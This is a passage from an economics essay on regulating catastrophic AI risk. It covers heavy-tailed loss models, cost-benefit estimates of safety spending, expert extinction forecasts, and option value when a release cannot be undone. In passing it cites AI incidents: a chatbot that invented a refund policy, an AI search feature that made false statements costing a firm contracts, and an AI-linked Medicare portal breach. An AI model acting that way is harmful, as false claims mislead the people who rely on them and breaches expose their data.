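|---|---|---|---|
| Filter | $1.2 million | $1.2 million | $1.1 million |
| Audits | Infinite | $9.7 million | $10 billion |
| Containment | Infinite | $10 million | $16 billion |

Cost-benefit analysis works well for the filter. The filter's value hardly depends on the tail, so a regulator could estimate it from past incidents. The value of audits and containment varies more than a thousandfold depending on assumptions that a regulator can't test against past incidents.

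Without a limit on losses, cost-benefit analysis can't determine how many audits to buy. Suppose one audit programme would prevent half of incidents and a larger one would prevent 90 per cent. At an index of 1, expected harm is infinite under both, and the difference between two infinite amounts is undefined. The larger programme is clearly safer, because it makes losses of every size rarer, but the calculation can't show whether the extra safety is worth $1 million or $1 billion.

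Containment is an example of Millner's middle case. Once it has raised the index from 1 to 1.1, the remaining expected harm is $11 million and ordinary marginal analysis works. This is a reason to prefer measures that thin the tail to measures that only make incidents less frequent. Weitzman similarly advised finding out how heavy the tail of climate change is and looking for ways to thin it quickly.

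### Does extinction set a limit?

Human extinction is the worst loss that most writers on AI consider, and it is limited in one sense because only so many people can die. If a statistical life is valued at $10 million, the deaths of 8 billion people are a loss of $80 quadrillion. Capping losses at that amount gives a mean loss per incident of $26 million at a tail index of 1 and $566 billion at 0.5. Every expected harm is now finite, so the condition for the best detection probability has a solution again.

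The answer may not be much use. With a possible loss of $80 quadrillion, the agency should hire the fourth inspector if that reduces the probability of extinction by one in a trillion. Nobody could show whether an inspector has that effect, and agencies that watch for asteroids or new diseases could make the same claim for their own staff. This is Nordhaus's asteroid problem again, with a very large number in place of infinity.

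The limit is also doubtful. The $10 million figure comes from what people pay to avoid small risks to themselves, and $80 quadrillion is hundreds of times what the world produces in a year. Weitzman's version avoids this problem because the payment in his formula cannot exceed what people have. It still depends on λ, however.

Millner pointed out that Weitzman's model measures the average welfare of living people, which makes little sense after extinction. If we instead add up everyone's welfare, the loss from extinction includes all the people who would otherwise have been born, and could be far larger than $80 quadrillion. Millner preferred to count a life as an improvement only if its welfare is above a set threshold, which makes the loss smaller. Treating extinction as the upper limit on losses therefore makes the calculation formally possible, but a regulator who picks a number for that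 limit is making a partly ethical choice on everyone else's behalf.

### Are AI losses heavy-tailed?

There is little direct evidence. Trout and colleagues compared public records of AI incidents with measures of AI use from 2023 to 2025. Incidents roughly doubled each year, but use grew much faster, so incidents per unit of use fell by about 80 per cent. They warn that their data are noisy and cover a short period.

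Over a similar period the worst losses seem to have grown. In 2022 an Air Canada chatbot invented a refund policy. By 2025 a solar company in Minnesota was suing Google, claiming that false statements by Google's AI search feature had made it lose contracts worth tens of millions of dollars. Trout and colleagues expect that some of the lawsuits over deaths could also settle for millions or tens of millions. They conclude that losses "could become heavy-tailed" if nobody makes much effort to control the largest ones.

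A growing maximum is weak evidence of a heavy tail, though. The largest loss tends to rise as incidents accumulate, even if the distribution stays the same. Four times as many incidents would typically double the largest loss at a tail index of 2 and quadruple it at an index of 1. The jump from a refund to tens of millions is much bigger than either increase, probably because people now use AI for more important things. Some of the sums are also claims that courts have yet to decide.

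A better reason to expect a heavy tail is that AI failures could spread, which already worries insurers. For example, someone could use AI to design a pathogen that infects millions of people. Trout and colleagues put American losses from the 2024 CrowdStrike software outage at tens of billions of dollars, and those from COVID-19 at about $20 trillion. Both show how much damage a spreading failure can do, although neither was an AI accident. Panic can add to the damage. The same group estimates that an AI disaster with about $100 billion of direct damage could cost the American economy several trillion dollars if insurers and investors suddenly withdrew.

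Loss records also omit most of the information in near misses. OpenAI's breach of the Medicare portal, for example, would appear as a loss close to zero. On this evidence, a regulator should take a heavy tail seriously but shouldn't trust anyone's estimate of the tail index.

### Pricing disasters that haven't happened

If a regulator can't estimate the tail from past losses, it might learn more from imagined ones. *Dark Speculation* (Carpenter, Ezell and colleagues, 2025) proposes combining scenario writing with insurance underwriting. An agency would write a detailed account of one catastrophe, including who does what and in what order. Underwriters who had no part in writing it would then estimate the catastrophe's probability and cost. The agency would add the result to its estimate from real incidents, publish both, and start on another scenario.

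The US Terrorism Risk Insurance Program already does part of this. It describes a specific hypothetical attack to insurers and asks them what they would lose. It asks mainly about losses, whereas Carpenter and colleagues would also ask for probabilities.

Suppose the underwriters estimate that a scenario has a 1 in 10,000 chance of happening each year and would cost $50 billion. That adds $5 million a year to the expected harm. An analyst who studied only past incidents might have had a 30 per cent chance of thinking of this risk unprompted, and so would underestimate the harm by $3.5 million a year on average. Having different people write and underwrite the scenarios guards against overestimating the harm. A vivid story can make a disaster seem likely, and underwriters with no stake in the story may be more willing to call it far-fetched.

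No later event shows whether the underwriters were right. Carpenter and colleagues assume that errors in the estimated losses average out to zero, which would make the total less precise without biasing it. That seems optimistic, because underwriters who read the same reports may all be wrong in the same direction. Carpenter and colleagues also assume a finite average loss and a further condition that rules out heavy tails as Weitzman defines them, so their method can't establish whether the tail is heavy.

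Nordhaus's earthquake test could still help a regulator. After each round, the regulator would recalculate the best enforcement level and see whether it had changed much. If the level stabilized, that would be mildly reassuring, although the writers might just have run out of ideas. Carpenter and colleagues themselves warn that the method could make analysts overconfident about dangers that nobody has imagined.

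The method looks most useful for estimating what a rule prevents. A detailed scenario includes points where someone could have stopped the disaster, so the agency can ask the underwriters to price the scenario twice, with the rule and without it. If strict access controls reduce the yearly probability of the $50 billion disaster from 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 25,000, the expected yearly harm falls from $5 million to $2 million. The $3 million difference would pay for fifteen inspectors, at $200,000 each, to enforce the controls.

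## How much prevention do cost-benefit estimates support?

Economists can avoid putting a price on extinction if they count only the lives of people alive today. Charles Jones did this in *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?* (2025) to estimate what the United States should spend on making AI less dangerous. He began with Covid-19, which had a mortality rate of about 0.3 per cent. Americans gave up nearly 4 per cent of GDP when they cut back economic activity to limit deaths. Many experts think AI poses at least as large a risk over the next decade, so Jones suggests that similar spending could be worthwhile.

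He accepts that the pandemic was short and that there is little reason to think 4 per cent was the right amount. The benefit of that spending was also fairly clear, since people who stayed at home infected fewer others. It is much less clear which spending would prevent an AI catastrophe.

Jones's second argument uses the value of a statistical life, about $10 million. At that value, avoiding a 1 per cent risk of death is worth $100,000 per person, more than a year's GDP per person (about $85,000). Spread over ten to twenty years, that is roughly 5 to 10 per cent of income a year. But people would pay this much only if the money removed the whole risk. The $10 million figure also comes from choices about small risks, such as paying $1,000 to avoid a 1-in-10,000 risk of death. Someone who would pay that may not be able to pay $100,000 to avoid a risk a hundred times larger.

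### How Jones's model works

In the model, people divide their income between consumption and prevention for a period of, say, ten years. At the end of the period, AI either kills everyone or does not. The best share of income to spend on prevention, s, satisfies

s/(1 − s) = η × δ × v

Here δ is the risk, and v is the value of a person's remaining life divided by a year's consumption, about 180. The elasticity η is the percentage by which the risk falls when spending rises by 1 per cent. With cautious values of 0.01 for η and 1 per cent for δ, the right-hand side is 1.8 per cent, so people should spend a little under 2 per cent of their income.

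The full model adds diminishing returns. In the baseline, the risk is 1 per cent and spending can remove at most half of it. Spending a year's GDP would remove half of that removable part. Jones finds that the best policy is to spend 15.8 per cent of GDP a year, which lowers the risk to 0.67 per cent. The table shows how his answer varies.

| Change from the baseline | Best spending per year, share of GDP |
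|---|---|
| None | 15.8% |
| Risk is 0.5% | 8.3% |
| Money can remove only a fifth of the risk | 5.9% |
| A year's GDP eliminates only a fifth of the removable risk | 7.2% |
| A life is worth $5 million | 8.3% |
| One future generation also counts | 29.5% |

Jones then ran the model 10 million times, randomly drawing the risk from 0 to 2 per cent, the removable share from 0 to 100 per cent, and the value of a life from $5 million to $15 million. The best amount to spend averaged 8.1 per cent of GDP, and it was at least 1 per cent in 65 per cent of runs. Gilson (2026) puts 1 per cent of GDP at more than $310 billion a year.

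The best amount to spend was zero in 33 per cent of runs, which combined a low risk with spending that did little to reduce it. From the baseline, dividing either the removable share or the effectiveness of spending by five makes the best amount zero, as does lowering the risk to 0.1 per cent. The 65 per cent figure therefore depends on the ranges Jones chose. About 95 per cent of his runs had a risk above 0.1 per cent, and someone who thinks the risk is lower would get zero far more often.

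The baseline answer is also hard to reconcile with valuing a life at $10 million. Spending 15.8 per cent of GDP for ten years would cost about $134,000 per person and reduce the risk of death by 0.33 percentage points, which is worth $33,000. The March 2025 version of the model seems to include ten years of spending when calculating the fall in risk, but only one year of lost consumption in the cost. If people bear the cost in all ten years, the baseline supports no spending until the risk reaches about 2.4 per cent. At a risk of 5 per cent, the best amount is 8.3 per cent of GDP a year. So Jones's conclusion can hold, but only for people who think the risk is several per cent.

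### How much risk is growth worth?

Rules that slow AI down also delay its benefits. In an earlier paper, *The A.I. Dilemma* (2023), Jones asked how much risk of extinction people should accept in return for faster growth. He supposes that AI raises growth to 10 per cent a year and carries a 1 per cent yearly risk of killing everyone, though he says he made up the risk figure to illustrate the trade-off.

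A year of life in the United States is worth about six times a year's consumption. This multiple rises as people get richer, because another purchase benefits them less and they would lose more by dying. In the model, people should keep using the AI until this multiple reaches the growth rate divided by the yearly risk, which is 10 here.

How soon that happens depends on γ, which measures how fast the value of extra consumption falls. If γ is 1, every doubling of consumption adds the same amount of welfare, and the multiple rises so slowly that people should use the AI for 40 years. They would become 55 times richer and accept a one-in-three chance of extinction. If γ is 2, each doubling adds half as much welfare as the one before, and people should stop after four and a half years, when they are 57 per cent richer and have taken a 4 per cent risk. If γ is 3, the acceptable risk is about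 2 per cent.

With γ at 2 or 3, welfare has an upper limit, so even infinite consumption would justify a one-off extinction risk of only 7.1 or 2.6 per cent respectively. Growiec and Prettner (2025), in *The Economics of p(doom)*, find that a planner should accept a one-off risk only if it is below 0.28 per cent.

Longer lives raise the acceptable risk much more than higher incomes do. If AI also halved the ordinary death rate, the one-off risk Jones finds acceptable with γ at 2 would rise from 4.9 to 29 per cent, because extra years of life don't lose value the way extra consumption does. This is a serious argument against rules that delay medical research. It is weaker against rules that make AI safer without much delay, because Jones compares only using the AI with not using it. He also treats a 10 per cent chance that everyone dies as no worse than the certain death of 10 per cent of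 people, and many would disagree.

### The case without future generations

In *How Much Should Governments Pay to Prevent Catastrophes?*, Shulman and Thornley argue that ordinary cost-benefit analysis already supports much more prevention than governments now pay for. They object to some philosophers' argument that preventing extinction matters above all because of the enormous number of people who might live in the future. They think this argument would have governments impose extreme sacrifices on living people for tiny reductions in risk, which voters would reject.

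"How Much Should Governments Pay to Prevent Catastrophes?" evaluates a package of American measures against nuclear war, engineered pandemics and AI disasters, costing less than $400 billion over a decade. It assumes the package lowers the chance of a catastrophe that kills at least 5 billion people by 0.1 percentage points. Each American's risk of death then falls by about 0.055 points, because such a catastrophe would kill at least five-ninths of humanity. Across 330 million people, the package saves 181,500 lives on average. At a cautious $7 million each, these lives are worth $1.27 trillion, or $646 billion after discounting at 7 per cent a year for ten years. About 80 per cent of the benefit goes to Americans who are already alive.

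The 0.1-point figure is the least carefully supported part of the calculation. Shulman and Thornley defend it by imagining all the ways the world might be, given present evidence, and judging that the package would prevent a catastrophe in at least 1 in 1,000 of them. They call this a low bar, and their own best estimate is 0.5 points. But the package would fail their cautious test if the true figure were below about 0.06 points.

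More than 90% of the costs they list are for biological threats, and at most $10 billion is for AI. They can justify the pandemic spending without predicting anything unprecedented. Covid-19 cost the United States an estimated $16 trillion, so lowering the yearly chance of another such pandemic by 0.2 percentage points is worth $32 billion a year. No past AI disaster supports a similar calculation. But the AI measures are cheap, and by the same cautious method, $10 billion would be well spent if it lowered the chance of a global catastrophe by about 1 in 65,000.

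### From spending to enforcement

The same arithmetic gives a value for a safety rule. A rule that lowers the risk of death by 1 in 10,000 for each of 340 million people saves 34,000 lives on average. At $10 million a life, it is worth $340 billion.

The value of enforcement includes only the compliance it adds. If companies responsible for half of the danger would have followed the rule anyway, making the others follow it is worth $170 billion. This figure also assumes that each company's compliance removes its own share of the danger. If any one company can release a dangerous ability to the whole world, compliance by nine companies out of ten may reduce the danger very little.

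A large benefit doesn't always require an enormous fine. If ten developers each account for a tenth of the $340 billion, one violation causes $34 billion of expected harm. If 20 per cent of violations are detected, a fine based on that harm would have to be $170 billion, which few companies could pay. But if the rule saves lives on this scale, the regulator should want every developer to comply, and a $200 million fine is enough for that, because a 20 per cent chance of paying it offsets the $40 million a developer would save by skipping the safeguard.

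### How much does a rule reduce the risk?

All these results depend on how much a rule reduces the risk, not on how large the risk is. A rule that has no effect on a 10 per cent risk is worth nothing, while a rule that eliminates a 0.1 per cent risk is worth $3.4 trillion. Nobody can measure a reduction of 1 in 10,000 by counting catastrophes before and after the rule. Forecasts of catastrophe don't provide the figure either. A forecaster may give a low probability because they expect governments to regulate, so a low forecast doesn't show that regulation is unnecessary.

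A few studies have asked directly how much mitigation would reduce the risk. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026), by Saeri, Graham and colleagues, surveyed 272 experts over three rounds. On average, they put the chance of a catastrophe from dangerous AI capabilities by 2030 at 21.5 per cent under present practices and 12 per cent with "pragmatic" mitigations. The survey didn't specify the mitigations, so different experts may have imagined different policies. It also counted either a million deaths or $100 billion of damage as a catastrophe. A cut of 9.5 points is worth $950 billion if the catastrophe is a million deaths, valued at $10 million each, but only $9.5 billion if it is $100 billion of damage.

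Forecasts about particular safeguards are more useful because, although they are still judgments, other experts can dispute them one safeguard at a time. *Forecasting LLM-Enabled Biorisk and the Efficacy of Safeguards* reports a survey of 46 specialists and 22 generalist forecasters on the risk of human-caused epidemics that kill 100,000 people. The median specialist put the yearly risk at 0.3 per cent, rising to 1.5 per cent if AI models gained certain abilities, such as matching a top team of virologists on a troubleshooting test. The specialists thought that safeguards on models and compulsory screening of synthetic DNA orders would bring the risk back close to its original level, according to *Forecasting Biosecurity Risks from LLMs*, a summary of the study. A reduction of 1.2 percentage points would be worth about $12 billion a year.

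Economic models can also estimate a reduction in risk, but only by assuming how well safety work performs. Gan (2026), in *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute*, finds that moving computing power from customers to safety research cuts the chance of catastrophe from 75 to 51 per cent, or from 25 to 14 per cent if the initial risk is lower. Gan describes these as results for a scenario built from risk judgments. They are useful for comparing ways to pay for safety research, but they can't show that a real rule would reduce the risk by 11 percentage points.

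### What probabilities do experts give?

The table compares median answers from several groups. The superforecasters are people with excellent records in forecasting tournaments.

| Who answered | Outcome | Median |
|---|---|---|
| AI researchers, 2023 | Human extinction or similar disempowerment | 5% |
| AI experts, 2022 | Extinction by 2100 | 3% |
| Superforecasters, 2022 | Extinction by 2100 | 0.38% |
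| AI experts, 2026, if progress is slow | Over 10% of people die within five years, by 2100 | 2% |
| AI experts, 2026, if progress is rapid | Over 10% of people die within five years, by 2100 | 10% |
| Audience at a Harvard event | Human extinction or similar disempowerment | 40–60% |

The 2023 figure comes from a survey in which 1,321 researchers answered this version of the question. Their mean answer was 16.2 per cent, and *Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%* (Kauk, 2026) reports that the middle 90 per cent of answers ranged from 0 to 70 per cent. The 2022 figures come from a months-long tournament in which participants tried to persuade each other and mostly failed. The 2026 figures come from the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026), which gave experts separate scenarios of slow and rapid progress. The Harvard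 audience had chosen to attend a debate about the danger, which *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) gives as one likely reason for their high answers.

Individuals disagree even more. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) lists estimates from below 0.01 per cent, by the AI researcher Yann LeCun, to 99.9 per cent, by the computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy. Some of the disagreement arises because people are answering different questions. *Will AI kill us all—or just make mathematicians obsolete?* (Klainerman, 2026) cites an OpenAI researcher who reportedly put the risk of extinction within three years at 70 per cent if governments neither regulate AI nor coordinate a slowdown.

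Language models' estimates vary much less than people's. Kauk put the 2023 question to 241 language models. Their median answer was 10 per cent, and the middle 90 per cent of answers fell between 3.5 and 15.8 per cent. These answers are poor evidence about the risk, because the models probably learned them from published human estimates. Nearly a fifth of the models' explanations referred to surveys, experts or forecasters.

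### Are the estimates too unreliable to use?

In *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy*, the computer scientists Narayanan and Kapoor argue that governments should not base policy on any of these numbers. Tokson's defence of precaution was a reply to them. In their view, a forecaster can justify a probability with past cases, as a car insurer does, or with a reliable theory, as astronomers do for asteroids. Because forecasters have neither for AI extinction, Narayanan and Kapoor consider the estimates guesses.

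A forecaster's good record on other questions is little reason to trust their estimate of a rare catastrophe. Narayanan and Kapoor imagine two forecasters, one who always gives the true probability and one who does the same but never goes below 1 per cent. Under a standard scoring rule, it would take about a hundred million forecasts to tell them apart. A forecaster could therefore exaggerate rare dangers a thousandfold and still have an excellent record. Narayanan and Kapoor also suspect that average estimates of AI risk are too high because of who gives them. Many people become AI researchers because they believe AI can change the world, and anyone who believes that can reasonably fear that the change will be for the worse. People who already give a high probability of disaster may also be more inclined to take up forecasting. Finally, Narayanan and Kapoor think a democratic government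 must justify restricting people's freedom, and that a guess is not enough to do so.

Hickman (2024), in *A Case for Nuanced Risk Assessment*, replies that everyone who takes a position on AI policy relies on some estimate. Narayanan and Kapoor believe that restricting AI development would probably increase the danger, and Hickman asks by how much. Stating a number makes such beliefs easier to compare and revise. For example, forecasters on Metaculus, the prediction site where Hickman works, raised the probability of a Russian invasion of Ukraine from 34 per cent in mid-December 2021 to 70 per cent on 11 February 2022, two weeks before the invasion. This suggests that forecasters can predict wars, which have many precedents, but it does little to show that anyone can predict extinction.

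Evidence can narrow disagreement about some of the steps towards a catastrophe. The Forecasting Research Institute's *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift* describes a randomised trial of whether AI helps people with laboratory work. After forecasters saw the results and each other's answers, their estimates of the risk of a human-caused outbreak moved closer together. The forecasters may have been copying one another, but the trial did give them relevant evidence.

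Narayanan and Kapoor are right that these numbers can't support a policy that is worthwhile at a risk of 5 per cent but wasteful at 0.5 per cent. That doesn't justify a regulator acting as if the risk were zero, which is also an estimate and no better supported. They recommend policies that make sense across a range of estimates, so it matters how wide the range is over which a given rule is worthwhile.

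### Cutting both estimates tenfold

Suppose again that there is a 1 per cent chance that AI kills everyone over the next decade, and that the $340 billion rule removes one-hundredth of that danger. The table shows the effect of dividing the probability and the rule's effectiveness by ten, first separately and then together.

| Chance of catastrophe in the decade | Share of it the rule removes | Value to Americans |
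|---|---|---|
| 1% | 1% | $340 billion |
| 0.1% | 1% | $34 billion |
| 1% | 0.1% | $34 billion |
| 0.1% | 0.1% | $3.4 billion |

An agency with 1,000 inspectors at $200,000 a year each would cost $2 billion over the decade. If ten developers also each spent $40 million a year on the safeguard, the total would be $6 billion. The rule is still easily worth this if only one of the two estimates is ten times too high, but not if both are.

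More expensive policies leave much less room for error. Spending 1 per cent of GDP a year would cost about $3.1 trillion over the decade and fails the cost-benefit test even in the first row of the table. To pass, it would have to remove about 9 per cent of a 1 per cent risk, or nearly all of a 0.1 per cent risk. Shulman and Thornley's package fails on their cautious assumptions if its effect is a tenth of what they assume. On their preferred assumptions, which make it worth about $8 trillion, it still passes at a tenth of the assumed effect but fails at a hundredth.

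The probability of catastrophe and the effectiveness of the safeguard matter equally in this calculation, but a regulator can learn about effectiveness sooner. It can pay skilled testers to attack the safeguard and count how often they succeed. If they get past it in nine out of ten attempts, the regulator should use the lower figure for effectiveness, whatever it believes about that probability.

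## Does irreversibility justify acting before harms are understood?

Testing a safeguard takes time, and meanwhile the regulator must decide whether to let the developer release the model. If nobody can undo the release, waiting may be better even when the expected benefits exceed the expected harm. The economists Kenneth Arrow and Anthony Fisher explained why in 1974, as did Claude Henry. According to *Scientific progress and irreversibility* (Gollier, Jullien and Treich, 2000), they showed that even a society that cares only about average outcomes should favour decisions that leave it more flexible later. The gain from keeping a choice open is called option value.

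Suppose a technology yields 10 in each of two periods and has a 10 per cent chance of causing an irreversible loss of 150. Releasing it now is worth 20 − 15 = 5 on average, so a regulator who had to choose between now and never would allow it. But suppose the regulator can wait one period and learn whether the technology is dangerous. If it is safe, which has a 90 per cent chance, society gains 10 in the second period. If it is dangerous, nobody releases it and society loses nothing. Waiting is therefore worth 9 on average, which is more than releasing it now.

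Now suppose that only a release can reveal the danger. The regulator then learns nothing by waiting. A later release would bring a benefit of 10 against an expected loss of 15, so the regulator would refuse it. Waiting is therefore worth nothing, and releasing now is better.

| | Time reveals the truth | Only release reveals the truth |
|---|---|---|
| Release now | 5 | 5 |
| Wait one period | 9 | 0 |

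Most evidence falls between these cases. Suppose studies done during the wait would find an existing danger with probability q. Waiting, and then releasing if the studies find no danger, is worth 14q − 5, which is better than releasing now only if q is above 71 per cent. A regulator who wants to delay a release therefore needs reason to expect that the studies would find a danger if there is one.

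### Learning while waiting

In *Regulating Transformative Technologies*, Acemoglu and Lensman (2024) model an economy in which every sector can switch from an old technology to a new one, such as AI, that improves faster. The new technology may turn out to be disastrous, in which case every sector using it suffers damage from some unpredictable date. Some of those sectors can then switch back, but others are stuck with the new technology. They assume that each year without a disaster makes people more confident that none is coming, whether or not anyone uses the technology.

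A sector should switch to the technology when this year's gain exceeds the expected loss from being stuck with it. That expected loss is the chance that the disaster begins this year, multiplied by the chance that the sector can't switch back and by everything it would then lose. As the technology improves and confidence in it grows, more sectors meet this condition, starting with those that would suffer least in a disaster.

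Their numerical example assumes an initial 20 per cent chance of a disaster, twice the median estimate of existential risk in a survey of AI experts. A disaster would take 20 years to arrive on average, half of the sectors using AI would be stuck with it, and the damage would be one to five times a sector's output. The old technology improves by 2 per cent a year, and the table applies their formula to two growth rates for the new technology.

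| Years without a disaster | Remaining chance of disaster | Best adoption if AI improves 2.6% a year | Best adoption if AI improves 3.8% a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 8.4% | 3% | 5% |
| 30 | 5.3% | 29% | 14% |
| 40 | 3.3% | 78% | 30% |
| 50 | 2.0% | 100% | 58% |
| 60 | 1.2% | 100% | 100% |

In Acemoglu and Lensman's model, society should eventually adopt a technology more slowly if it improves faster. They assume that a more capable technology does more damage when it goes wrong, so faster improvement makes the potential damage grow faster. Faster improvement also puts more of the technology's benefits in the distant future, so a short delay sacrifices a smaller share of them. The result reverses in sectors where the damage would be smaller than the technology's output.

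Without regulation, companies adopt the technology too quickly because they bear only part of the damage. A regulator could correct this with a tax equal to the expected harm to others. On the slower growth path, a sector that would do others damage equal to its own output should pay 15 per cent of that output after 20 years and 6 per cent after 40. If the regulator can't set a separate tax for each sector, it can ban the technology from the most dangerous sectors until the risk has fallen.

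These results are a good argument against adopting AI everywhere at once, but the time scale for adoption depends on guesses. The most important assumption is that people learn about AI's harms equally fast whether or not they use it. Acemoglu and Lensman defend this assumption by arguing that people can gradually recognise many misuses without widespread adoption, but they acknowledge that people might learn more by trying the technology in a few sectors.

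### Learning by using

*How Learning About Harms Impacts the Optimal Rate of Artificial Intelligence Adoption* (Gans, 2024) assumes that people have to use AI to discover its harms. Laboratories can test drugs and building materials, but a new social media algorithm may look harmless until millions of people change their behaviour in response to it.

In one model, a regulator chooses how widely to adopt AI in each of two periods. If AI is harmful, the harm exceeds the benefit, and both are proportional to adoption. The chance of noticing an existing harm in the first period equals the level of adoption, so it is 30 per cent at 30 per cent adoption, and with no adoption the regulator learns nothing.

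Suppose full adoption brings a benefit of 10 per period, and a harm of 50 per period if AI is harmful. Without learning, the regulator should adopt AI only if the chance that it is harmful is below 20 per cent. At 30 per cent, the first period brings an expected loss of 5. But full adoption reveals whether AI is harmful. If the regulator can then withdraw a harmful AI, the second period has a 70 per cent chance of bringing a gain of 10 and otherwise brings nothing. The expected total over the two periods is 2, so adoption is worthwhile.

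The next table shows the best level of first-period adoption for these numbers, ignoring discounting.

| Chance that AI is harmful | No learning | Learning by using, reversible | Learning by using, irreversible |
|---|---|---|---|
| 15% | 100% | 100% | 71% |
| 22% | 0% | 100% | 44% |
| 30% | 0% | 100% | 0% |

When adoption is reversible, the chance to learn favours faster adoption. When it is irreversible, an optimistic regulator should hold back a little, while a slightly pessimistic one should adopt a little to learn more. Irreversibility therefore weakens Gans's argument for speed but does not always defeat it.

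Some AI releases are much easier to reverse than others. A developer can switch off a model that runs on its own servers, but it can't recall weights it has published, because anyone can keep a copy. A regulator could therefore reasonably allow the first kind of release and delay the second.

Gans writes mainly about job losses, misinformation and cyberattacks, and his argument is persuasive where such harms appear gradually. It is much less persuasive for a catastrophe, because the first clear sign of harm may be the catastrophe itself. In the earlier example where only release reveals the truth, release is better because its benefits exceed the expected loss. The regulator can't use what it learns, because the loss has already happened. Problems may also take a long time to show up after release, as they did in the Medicare breach.

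### A limited trial before release

A regulator can also let a few people use the technology first. In the earlier example with a possible loss of 150, 5 per cent of users might try the technology in the first period. If they suffer only 5 per cent of any loss and their experience reveals whether the technology is harmful, the trial is worth about 8.8. That is nearly as good as learning this by waiting, and much better than a full release.

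*Regulating Artificial Intelligence* (Guerreiro, Rebelo and Teles, 2026) examines whether charges could persuade developers to run trials of the right size. Charging the developer for whatever harm occurs is enough if the developer and the regulator agree about the risks, but the paper assumes that developers are more optimistic. Suppose a developer would earn $100 million from a release that the regulator thinks has a 10 per cent chance of doing $5 billion of harm. The regulator expects $500 million of harm, but the developer puts the chance at 1 per cent, expects to pay $50 million and goes ahead. It would do so even if it could pay the whole $5 billion.

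The regulator could instead charge $500 million in advance, which would stop the release. Finding a charge that produces the right trial is harder. An optimistic developer expects the trial to go well and lead to a profitable release, so it wants a larger trial than the regulator does. If the chance of learning something rises with the square root of the number of testers, a developer that values the information twice as highly, relative to the cost of each tester, wants four times as many testers. The right charge therefore depends on each developer's beliefs, which the regulator can't observe. If asked, developers would pretend to be more pessimistic to pay less.

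Guerreiro and his co-authors find that the regulator can reach the optimum by controlling the trial directly. The regulator limits the number of users, studies the results, and then either approves a full release or orders the developer to withdraw the product. Every developer in the model is at least as optimistic as the regulator, so each runs the largest trial allowed, whatever its exact beliefs. The policy also works when developers couldn't pay for the harm. Some companies may run such trials voluntarily. In April 2026 Anthropic released its Claude Mythos model to a restricted group, in an effort called Project Glasswing, to learn about the risks before a wider release.

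This policy handles disagreement better than a fine does, but it is optimal only according to the regulator's beliefs. If the regulator is too pessimistic, it will block useful products. The trial must also limit the harm. If a single user could cause the entire loss of 150, perhaps by building a weapon, a trial with 5 per cent of users could carry the full expected loss of 15 and be worse than no release.

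For irreversible releases, Guerreiro and colleagues recommend approving those whose expected benefits exceed their expected harm and forbidding the rest. They give the future no weight in this case, which leaves out any evidence the regulator could gain by waiting. Safety testers in a secure laboratory might still provide that evidence before the public gets access.

### Should charges include a margin for caution?

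Weisbach (2012), in *Should Environmental Taxes Be Precautionary?*, concludes that a pollution tax should equal the expected harm from a little more pollution, given what people know now. In his view, the option value of waiting does not justify a higher charge, even if the harm may be irreversible and people expect to learn more.

The two-period example shows how an ordinary charge, without any surcharge, can be enough to make a developer wait. Suppose the developer receives all the benefits and must pay the expected loss of 15 if it releases the technology now. It would then gain 5. If it waits until the truth is known, it will pay nothing for a safe technology and has a 90 per cent chance of earning 10, so it prefers to wait.

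A race between developers could remove the incentive to wait. If waiting gives a rival a 50 per cent chance of taking the whole market, the developer expects to gain only 4.5 by waiting, compared with 5 by releasing now. Waiting is still better for society if the rival would also release only a safe product. A surcharge of more than 0.5 would restore the incentive, though a rule that made both developers wait would be simpler. The ordinary charge also fails if the developer can't pay it, or doesn't believe that the regulator will lower it when good news arrives.

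### When better information justifies less caution

Many harms come from accumulated use rather than one decision, as with carbon dioxide building up in the atmosphere. Suppose people consume a product in two periods, its accumulated use causes damage of uncertain severity, and scientists learn more about that severity between the periods. Gollier and colleagues studied whether people should consume less at first because they expect to know more later.

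The prospect of better science has two opposing effects on how much people consume now. They expect to be better off because they will be able to adjust their later consumption to the evidence, so they have less reason to limit consumption now. But responding to what scientists find also makes their future more variable, and prudent people prepare for that by consuming less now.

In economics, prudence measures how strongly a person saves in response to future risk. Gollier and colleagues prove that, without irreversibility, the prospect of better information justifies more caution now only if prudence is more than twice risk aversion. In the standard formula for welfare, risk aversion at consumption c is γ/c and prudence is (γ + 1)/c, so the condition holds only if γ is below 1. If γ is 2, the value Weitzman used for his own measure of risk aversion, the prospect of better science justifies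 consuming more now.

Irreversibility by itself still favours caution in this model, but other effects can outweigh it. In the simulation with γ at 0.5, first-period consumption falls from 10 with no information to 4 with the most informative science considered. If people can't remove what has already accumulated, consumption falls below 2. With γ at 2 and the same irreversibility, a little more information can reduce or increase consumption, depending on how much people already expect to learn.

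Some AI harms grow with use, such as students' dependence on chatbots. A regulator can't justify restrictions on these uses today merely by pointing out that the evidence will be better in five years, because people could compensate by using less AI then. This argument is less relevant to a single catastrophic release, because using less AI afterwards couldn't make up for it.

### Regulation can be irreversible too

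Sunstein (2008), in *Two Conceptions of Irreversible Environmental Harm*, points out that any loss is in some sense irreversible, because time runs in only one direction. Such losses include the money a company spends on a safeguard it turns out not to need and the benefits people miss while waiting for a product.

Suppose a rule would cost developers $40 million, which they could never recover, and there is a 10 per cent chance that the danger it prevents is real. A real danger would do $300 million of harm in each of the next two years. Imposing the rule now prevents $60 million of expected harm, for an expected net gain of $20 million. If the regulator will know the truth in a year, it can wait and impose the rule only if the danger is real. The rule would then prevent $300 million of harm in the second year at a cost of $40 million, a net gain of $260 million. A 10 per cent chance of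 that gain is worth $26 million, so the regulator should wait.

If the danger would do $600 million of harm a year, acting now gains $80 million and waiting gains $56 million. The gains are equal if the harm is $360 million a year. Option value is therefore a reason to delay the rule when the harm in the meantime is modest, but catastrophic harm can easily outweigh it.

Saphores and Carr find a similar pattern for pollution that accumulates. When uncertainty is small, the irreversibility of the damage favors acting early, while the irreversibility of the spending to prevent it favors waiting. When uncertainty is large enough, society should cut emissions immediately. To justify early action with this result, an AI regulator would still have to judge whether its own uncertainty is large enough.

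### What delay costs people alive now

The philosopher Nick Bostrom thinks the most serious harm from delay is that people die while they wait. In *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* (2026), he considers AI capable enough to cure diseases and reverse ageing. About 170,000 people die every day, and he compares launching such an AI to risky surgery for a patient who will otherwise die.

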